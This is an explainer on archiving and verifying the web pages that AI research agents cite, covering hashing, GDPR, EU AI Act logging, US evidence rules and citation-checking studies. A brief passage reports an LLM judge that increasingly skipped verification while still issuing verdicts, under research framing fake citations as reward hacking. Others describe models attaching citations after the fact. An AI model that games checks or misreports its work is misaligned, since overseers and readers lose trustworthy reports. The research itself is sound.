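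If the operator also deletes the random value, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text, as long as the value was long enough and never leaked. However, the hash can then no longer be used to verify a copy of the cited page. The operator can still leave it in a hash chain or Merkle tree so that the other entries continue to pass their checks. The EDPB describes a similar case on a blockchain, where an entry is no longer meaningful but still supports the integrity of the rest.

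The guidelines are about blockchains, and they are regulators' advice, not a court ruling. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice took a more flexible view, holding that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. That depends largely on whether the recipient has a realistic way to identify the person. A timestamping service that receives only a hash made with a secret random value probably can't identify anybody, but the operator that holds the page can.

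Public logs need particular care because their entries are hard to remove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, whether readable, encrypted or hashed, and says that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. An operator that wants outside evidence of its log should publish a single root hash each day, computed from entries that each include their own random value, instead of a separate hash for every page.

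### What the EU AI Act requires operators to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

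An agent that writes general research reports usually isn't high-risk, but one that searches the web for information on job applicants and ranks them very likely is. Annex III also includes systems meant to help judges research facts and law, so a research agent sold to courts could fall under the Act, though the same software sold to journalists would not.

Providers and deployers both have to keep the logs that are under their control. Providers develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers use one professionally, so an operator that develops and runs its own agent may be both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

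Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require logs to include the text of the web pages an agent reads. It mentions input data only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits, and only when a search has led to a match. Since the legislators named input data there, they probably didn't mean every other high-risk system to store all of its input. A log of addresses, times and hashes might therefore comply. But the operator of a hiring agent could hardly investigate a wrongful rejection without the text that the agent read, so the duty to record events relevant to risk is an argument for keeping the text.

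*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many failures arise in delegation, oversight and grounding. No court has confirmed this reading of the Act.

### Records that a firm may not delete

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required American securities dealers to keep business communications for three years and some other records for six. A firm that keeps them electronically can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. Since 2023 it can instead use a system with a complete audit trail, which records every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that the firm can recreate the original.

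If a dealer's agent writes a report and the firm sends it to clients, the report is a business communication. The rule doesn't specifically mention the web pages the report draws on, and it is unclear whether a page fetched by software counts as a communication the firm has received. A cautious firm would store snapshots of those pages under the same conditions as the report, since its compliance staff may have to explain where a figure came from.

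Courts can also order a party to stop deleting records. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order was part of copyright litigation in New York. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved. Wang later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Most of the users weren't involved in the lawsuit, so an operator shouldn't promise users that it will always delete their data on schedule.

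A party to an American lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence even without such an order, as soon as it can reasonably foresee the case. If evidence is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and it can't be replaced, the court may impose penalties. An operator that receives a serious complaint should therefore suspend automatic deletion of the snapshots concerned. If the GDPR also applies, the operator can't refuse an erasure request on the ground that an American order legally obliges it to keep the data, because the exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law. It would have to rely on the exception for legal claims instead.

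| Rule | Who has to keep records | Minimum period | Does it cover cited pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months | Not expressly |
| EU anti-money-laundering rules | Banks and other covered firms | Five years after the customer relationship ends, according to EDPB | Possibly, if an agent's findings form part of a customer check |
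| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities dealers | Three or six years | Unclear for the page, yes for a report sent to clients |
| Preservation order | The party named in the order | Until the court lifts it | If the order's wording includes them |

### Bringing a snapshot into an American court

Before an American federal court admits a document, the party offering it must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the document is what the party claims. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, calls this a low standard. Testimony from the person who captured the page can meet it, and so can evidence that the capture system produces accurate results.

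Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since 2017, can replace the live witness with a written certificate from a qualified person. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the log of a fetch. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic files, which the certifier normally checks by comparing hashes. For the fares page, the operator could proceed as follows:

1. An engineer describes in a certificate how the software fetched and stored the page on 3 March.
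2. The engineer copies the stored file, computes the hash of both files and certifies that they match.
3. The operator gives the other side the certificate and the file in time to challenge them before trial.

The certificate shows only that the court's copy matched the operator's stored file on the day of copying. Ruling out edits before that day still requires a hash made in March.

The evidence an operator needs also depends on what it claims about the snapshot. The certificate is good support for the claim that the operator's software received this content, but the claim that the transit company published it needs further evidence, such as an archive's copy or testimony from the company.

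The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true, can apply even to an authentic page. A snapshot can show whether the agent copied its source correctly, whether or not the price on the page was right. But if the operator wants to prove that passengers paid 2.40, the page is the transit company's out-of-court statement, and the operator needs an exception to the rule. If the transit company were the opposing party, the exclusion for an opponent's own statements would cover the page.

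### How courts have treated the Wayback Machine

Federal appeals courts have accepted captures from the Wayback Machine when a witness explained where the captures came from. In *United States v. Bansal* (2011), a witness described how the archive works and compared its captures with other copies already admitted as evidence. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the court relied on similar testimony from an Internet Archive employee.

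Courts disagree about whether archived pages need formal proof. Some trial judges have taken judicial notice of them, meaning they accepted the pages without such proof because nobody could reasonably question the source. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a private internet archive doesn't meet that test. A party can instead ask the Internet Archive for its standard affidavit, a sworn statement about how it makes its captures. According to the affidavit, the date of a capture applies to the HTML file and not necessarily to its images. This difference in dates also produced the mismatched CNN homepages.

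The affidavit is more independent than the operator's own certificate, but it can't establish what the agent read.

### Qualified timestamps in the European Union

Under the eIDAS regulation, courts throughout the EU presume that a "qualified" timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data hasn't changed since, unless someone proves otherwise. A timestamp is qualified if it meets the regulation's technical requirements and comes from a provider that a national authority supervises.

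An ordinary timestamp doesn't get this presumption, but a court can't reject it as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified. A timestamp in the common RFC 3161 format isn't necessarily qualified, so an operator should check that the provider appears on an official EU list. The presumption doesn't cover where the text came from, which no trusted timestamp shows.

### Proposed American rules on AI evidence

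The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has worked on AI for three years but has not yet changed any rule. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Public consultation ended in February 2026, and in May the committee revised the draft instead of advancing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

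The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple instruments. Trial lawyers objected that it might cover surveillance footage and location data, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Automatic web captures could have raised the same problem. The revised draft covers only AI, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A stored server response is a recording, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to it. The rule is more likely to apply to an agent's report offered as proof of the fare, at least if the agent did the kind of analysis an expert would do.

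Snapshots could help such a report meet the test. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator that had deleted the pages would have little evidence to present on these questions.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present some evidence of this. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. This standard is higher than usual and would apply to certified records too. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the ordinary low standard would still apply if the operator changed 2.60 to 2.40 by hand, even though that forgery would mislead a court just as much.

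At a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, experts from OpenAI and Meta warned the committee that faked audio and video are becoming harder to detect. The committee seems divided, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. Critics have suggested abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), which covers systems that produce accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts a committee memo's warning that this could make "simple machine-generated evidence" harder to authenticate. Capture logs would be among the evidence affected, although the certificates under Rule 902 would remain.

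### An erasure request during a dispute

Suppose the agent also reported on 3 March that the transit company had suspended a ticket inspector, and cited a notice on the company's website. The stored text reads:

```
Notice of 2 March
Inspector Jan Novak suspended
Passengers reported overcharging
```

In May the company, which has already removed the notice, denies ever announcing a suspension and threatens to sue the operator. On 20 May Novak, whom an inquiry has since cleared, asks the operator to erase everything it holds about him. The operator normally has one month to respond, until 20 June, but can take two more months if the request is complex.

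The exception for legal claims lets the operator keep what it needs to defend itself, including the word "suspended", which the company disputes. The operator may still have to correct the report or remove Novak's name from it while the snapshot stays in storage. The snapshot remains an accurate record of the March notice, but it needs a note that the inquiry cleared him.

**Restricted access** is the best choice while the lawsuit is a real possibility. The operator moves the notice and any queries that name Novak to a store that only its lawyers and an independent auditor can open, and logs each visit. Under the GDPR's matching procedure, restriction of processing, the operator can still store the data and use it for legal claims.

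**Redaction with a retained hash** means storing "Inspector [name removed] suspended" and keeping the March hash of the original text. The redacted text no longer matches that hash. Keeping the hash can also undo the redaction, because an outsider can put each inspector's name into the text and hash it until one result matches.

Both problems are solved if, in March, the operator hashed the page in pieces, each with its own random value. It can then delete the name and its random values, and a checker can still verify everything else against the original root. But each piece has to be a single word, because if the operator had hashed the whole line as one piece, it would have to remove "suspended" along with the name. For a page of 1,700 words, random values of 16 bytes each take up about 27 KB, almost three times as much as the text. If the operator hashed only the whole page, an auditor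 can compare the original with the redacted copy before the original is deleted, and sign a statement that only the name is missing.

**Deletion with a logged reason** removes the saved copy and leaves an entry such as "erased 18 June, GDPR request 88". The entry must not include the person's name, even as part of a web address ending in "jan-novak". Before the deletion, an auditor can record that the notice contained the quoted words, so that the result of the check remains after the saved copy is gone.

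| Option | What a checker can still do | What it costs the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Compare the report with the complete page | Ordinary readers have to rely on the auditor or the court |
| Redaction with a retained hash | Confirm "suspended" and the surrounding text | No way to confirm that the notice was about Novak |
| Deletion with a logged reason | See that a page existed, and read any auditor's finding | No way to repeat the check or look for a misleading context |

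If nobody were threatening to sue, for example if a single reader just doubted the report, the operator would have a much weaker reason to keep the name, and redaction would be the better choice. Redaction may not make Novak unidentifiable, since his colleagues will remember who was suspended in March, so the GDPR may still apply to the redacted page. Once the dispute is over, the operator should redact or delete the notice unless it has another duty to keep it. It also has to tell anyone it gave the page to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it saved the notice in a public archive, it can ask the archive to remove the copy but can't delete it itself.

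## What can a checker conclude from a snapshot?

A checker who has the text an agent received can tell whether the agent reported its source correctly. Comparing that text with the live page shows whether the source has changed since the agent read it. Neither step shows that the source was right, that the agent consulted the best sources, or that it got the claim from the cited page.

### Checking the bus fare in May

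The report of 3 March states that a single ticket costs 2.40 euros. On 12 May a reader complains, and a checker obtains the operator's record. The check has five steps:

1. **Confirm that the record is intact.** The checker hashes the stored text and compares the result with a hash that somebody other than the operator has held since March. If the two differ, the file can't settle the complaint.
2. **Find the passage.** The character positions lead to "Single ticket 2.40", which matches the stored quotation. The checker also reads the surrounding text, in case a heading limits the price to some passengers.
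3. **Judge whether the passage supports the claim.** The ticket and the price match. The stored text doesn't name a currency, so the agent took the word "euros" from somewhere else.
4. **Compare with the live page.** In a browser, the page now shows 2.60 and the notice "New prices from 1 April".
5. **Report the result.** The checker includes enough detail for somebody else to repeat the check.

It is best to judge the stored passage before opening the live page, because a checker who has just seen 2.60 may be quicker to find fault with 2.40. The result might look like this:

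```
claim      A single ticket costs 2.40 euros
snapshot   3 March 2026, hash matches the one printed in the report
passage    "Single ticket 2.40", characters 6 to 24
support    yes, except for the currency
live page  12 May 2026, "Single ticket 2.60"
verdict    supported then, changed since
```

### The four verdicts

| Verdict | What the checker found | What it says about the agent |
|---|---|---|
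| Supported then and now | The claim matches both the snapshot and the live page | It reported the page correctly |
| Supported then, changed since | The claim matches the snapshot but not the live page | It reported the page correctly, though its tool may have supplied an old copy |
| Never supported | The text the agent received contradicts the claim or lacks it | It misread the page, added something or attached the wrong link |
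| Cannot be checked | The snapshot is missing, altered or incomplete | Nothing by itself, but many such results count against the operator |

A live page can also make a wrong citation look right. Suppose the stored text shows 2.60, the agent wrote 2.40, and the company then cut the fare to 2.40 in April. A reader who opens the link in May will see 2.40, but the verdict is still "never supported".

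That verdict applies only to the text the model received. If the fetching tool left out the price, the agent's mistake was to state a figure that wasn't in that text. The checker should also note whether the text contradicts the claim or just doesn't include it, since a contradiction is usually more serious.

Sometimes an agent finds a claim on one page and credits another. It might read the fare in a newspaper article and cite the transit company's fares page without opening it. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and agents, recommends recording where an agent found a claim separately from the source it credits. The checker can't check the fares page, but can report that the agent took the price from the article and cited a page it hadn't read.

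A checker should record citations that cannot be checked separately from those that fail the check. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models that search the web, marks every score for a citation to a government website that no longer existed as unevaluable, instead of counting the dead site against the source.

An operator with thousands of citations will probably use a language model as the judge, and the model's behavior can change during a long run. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a model judged whether 31,980 citations referred to real works. The share it confirmed as real fell from 46% to 37% over a stretch of 7,500 citations and then recovered to 43%, although the mix of citations stayed the same. During that stretch, the share it reported making no effort to verify rose from under 2% to 13%. The records had no timestamps, so the researchers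 had to infer the timing from the order of the entries. Each verdict should therefore be stored with its date, the judge's version and the hash of the text it judged.

### A judge that fetched the pages again

Onweller and colleagues tested links, topic and factual support separately, and found that factual support fell as they allowed more tool calls. It fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. They report an average fall of about 42%, but this is the mean of those two percentage-point figures, which are too far apart for it to describe either model well.

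| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every limit, so a reader who only clicked on the links would have noticed nothing wrong. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Some of the rates may rest on very few citations. For example, 78.6% could be 11 supported claims out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5.

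The evaluation program fetched the page again for the judge, using an extractor that could run scripts, so the judge's text could differ from the agent's even if the website hadn't changed. This probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because the program treated the reports the same way at every limit, but it does make individual failures hard to interpret.

With snapshots, a checker could have distinguished the agent's own errors from changed pages, blocked visits and sentences that the agent's tool had cut off. The judge could still have overlooked a supporting sentence, but someone else could have repeated the judgment on the same text. A program could also still have linked a citation to the wrong sentence of the report.

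### The same citations against stored and live text

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) comes close to the experiment that would settle how much this matters. Zhang used 6,156 claims, each paired with a source, from ExpertQA, the set of experts' questions that Rao and colleagues also used. ExpertQA includes a passage of evidence from 2023 for each pair. Zhang fetched the cited pages again in October 2026 and had a language model compare each claim with both the stored passage and the closest-matching part of the live page.

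Most of the claims couldn't be checked against the live page at all:

- 11.0% of the pairs had a dead address.
- 36.4% failed in some other visible way, for example because the site blocked the request.
- 12.2% returned a success code but not the page's content. The program might have received an error message, a test for human visitors or an empty frame waiting for scripts.
- 40.5% returned a usable page.

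Among the usable pages, the judge accepted the stored passage as support in 981 pairs. In 5.8% of these, the live page no longer supported the claim. When Zhang instead treated every response with a success code as the real page, the apparent rate of drift rose to 21.9%. That count included 274 changes, of which 217 were responses that were unusable according to Zhang's labels.

A checker who relies on the live page can therefore mistake a failed download for a changed source, and may then blame the agent. But the 40.5% is partly due to Zhang's method, which used a simple program that obeyed robots.txt files. A browser got a success code from 43.5% of the pages that had blocked the program. A person could have checked more of the claims, though not those whose sources had dead addresses.

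The 5.8% is also uncertain. By the paper's figures, the judge accepted the stored passage in only about 40% of the roughly 2,490 pairs that had a usable live page. Yet the dataset's earlier assessments had rated the support in every pair as complete or partial. A more lenient judge might have found a different rate of drift. The stored text was also only a passage from each page, and the answers came from 2023 systems. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on complete snapshots of what a research agent read.

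### Tests on frozen web pages

Researchers who compare agents also need pages that stay the same. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on real websites stopped working within a year. Running an agent again doesn't recreate its evidence. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) put the same queries to a research assistant twice, and between 34% and 95% of the works cited the first time were cited again, depending on the query.

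One remedy is to have every agent search the same fixed collection. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of 100,195 documents for 830 difficult questions. Human annotators confirmed which documents contained the evidence for each answer, and the researchers added others that looked relevant but weren't.

With the documents fixed, they could change one part of the system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a search program that matches words, and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. The share of its citations that led to documents marked as evidence rose from 72% to 83%. On the live web, some of this improvement might have come from changes in the pages or in a commercial search engine. (The citation score doesn't test whether a document supports the particular sentence that cites it.)

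The fixed collection is less realistic in several ways. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions that each needed at least one page they couldn't retrieve, so the test leaves out some of the pages that cause agents the most trouble. In the main test, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, less than a tenth of the average length. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35% to 44%.

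The collection is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many (the paper describes this as about tenfold). Accuracy changed by only about one to three percentage points, but the two models they tested had answered at most about 10% of the questions correctly with the smaller collection. *CORE* (2026) uses a later version of the test with 553 million documents. That version includes only questions that its collection can answer, whereas an agent on the open web has no assurance that the pages it can search contain an answer.

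In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) found that agents restricted to a large set of stored pages performed comparably to agents on the live web across 89 research tasks. But the continuing version on frozen pages leaves out commercial research tools, according to *a guide for llm assisted web research*, a post about those tests. These tools produce the reports most readers see, but they normally come with their own web access, so an outsider can't easily confine them to stored pages.

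Some tests require frozen pages. FutureSearch, the company behind *Deep Research Bench*, also has agents forecast events whose outcomes are already known, using 2,386 questions and a frozen collection of web pages. On the live web, an agent could look up what happened.

A frozen collection also goes out of date. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared copies of software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025, between which the LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. An agent could score well on the older copy with answers that are no longer useful. Similarly, a checker can use a snapshot of the fares page to check a report from March, but not to find today's fare.

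### What no snapshot shows

A snapshot can't establish whether the source is right, because an agent can accurately report a false page. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that AI search services cited pages researchers had published about invented concepts. Some citations persisted after the researchers deleted the pages. A checker with a snapshot of such a page would mark the citation "supported then" and would need an independent source to discover that the concept doesn't exist.

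Checking citations against snapshots doesn't show whether the agent ignored better sources. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues found that deep research agents gave highly one-sided answers to debatable questions. A one-sided answer can quote every source correctly, so it can pass the check and still mislead the reader.

The full list of pages an agent fetched can help a checker find some of what the agent left out. If the agent opened the transit company's notice of a new fare but reported only the old one, the list shows that it opened the notice, and the stored text shows what it omitted. A log of search results adds pages the agent could have opened but didn't. Neither record can reveal a good source that the search never returned, or a fetch that the operator left off the list.

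Agents differ in how much of this they disclose. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Tongyi Deep Research provides its queries, the pages it retrieved and its intermediate summaries. Google's Gemini Deep Research provides only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it retrieved, so an outsider can see that it opened the notice but can't check its text.

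A claim that the snapshot supports may not have come from the page. The model may have known the fare from its training data and then found a page that agreed. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the model also used the source to produce the claim. A checker with a snapshot has only the model's input and output, and the paper argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from those alone, because the text can be identical whether or not the model used the source.

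One study looked inside a small model by running it with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, then swapping parts of its internal calculations between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on the document and the question mentioning the same name. The study tested only this model, mostly on simple factual questions, so larger research agents may work differently.

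Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the problem without examining the model's internals. A model answered questions from five numbered passages and gave one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a television episode, which mentioned him only in the copied words.

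On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the claims. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for 3%. Without the added words, the model repeated its original answer exactly, so the added words caused the change. Three versions of the model that their developers had trained to search behaved much the same.

These were small open models, and Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages instead of letting the models search. A citation that moves so easily is poor evidence of where the answer came from, although the original citation may still have been faithful.

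The record sometimes contains a clue that the fare came from elsewhere, such as a logged draft that gives it before the agent fetched the page. An unusual error can be evidence that the agent did use the page. If the page had misprinted the fare as 2.04 and the report repeated it, the agent almost certainly took it from that page or a copy of it.

### Re-checking live pages on a schedule

An operator can look for changes before a reader complains. For each cited page, a program could work as follows:

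1. It fetches the page and records what came back, such as the page itself, a block, an error message or an unrelated homepage.
2. It extracts the text with the same program as before and compares the hash with the previous one. If they match, the check is finished.
3. If they differ, it looks for the stored quotation. If the passage is still there, the program notes that something else on the page has changed, and checks whether a new heading or note affects the meaning.
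4. If the passage is missing or has a different number, a person or a model compares the two versions and updates the verdict.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses hashes of readable text in this way to look for changes between daily samples of cited pages.

For the first step, Zhang tested a simple filter. It flags a response if the text is shorter than 930 characters, if the site has redirected the request to its homepage, or if the response resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. The filter caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. It caught 79% of the unusable responses when the made-up addresses that Zhang had included as a test were left out. The filter would flag the 40-character fares page, so a checker should visit flagged pages with a browser before drawing a conclusion. Browser visits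 took a median of 19.7 seconds, against 1.6 seconds for a simple request, so it makes sense to reserve them for flagged pages.

How often to check depends on the page. A price or an office-holder's name should be checked every week or so, while a published court ruling may need only one check a year. For a million reports with about 41 links each, a single round could take about 41 million requests, so an operator should check each shared source only once per round and give priority to reports that people still open.

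Looking at the page again is much more reliable than giving each verdict a fixed expiry date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) examined 18,543 stored verdicts on descriptions of tools for AI agents and found that 747 (4%) concerned text that was no longer published. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start because the judging program had read an old copy, and only 13 had passed their expiry date. An operator that re-checks cited web pages through a cache could make the same mistake as the judging program.

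When a source has changed, the operator should leave the original sentence and its snapshot in place and add a dated note beside the citation, such as "This page showed 2.40 on 3 March and 2.60 on 12 May." Silently replacing the figure would confuse anyone who had already quoted the report. If the program couldn't open the page, the operator should note that instead, because a failed visit isn't evidence of a change.

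*Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a dataset. Old versions stay online unchanged, each with a notice naming the version that replaced it, and a separate index gives the current status. An operator could print a link to such an index in every report, so that a reader with a PDF downloaded in March can find out in May that the fare has gone up.
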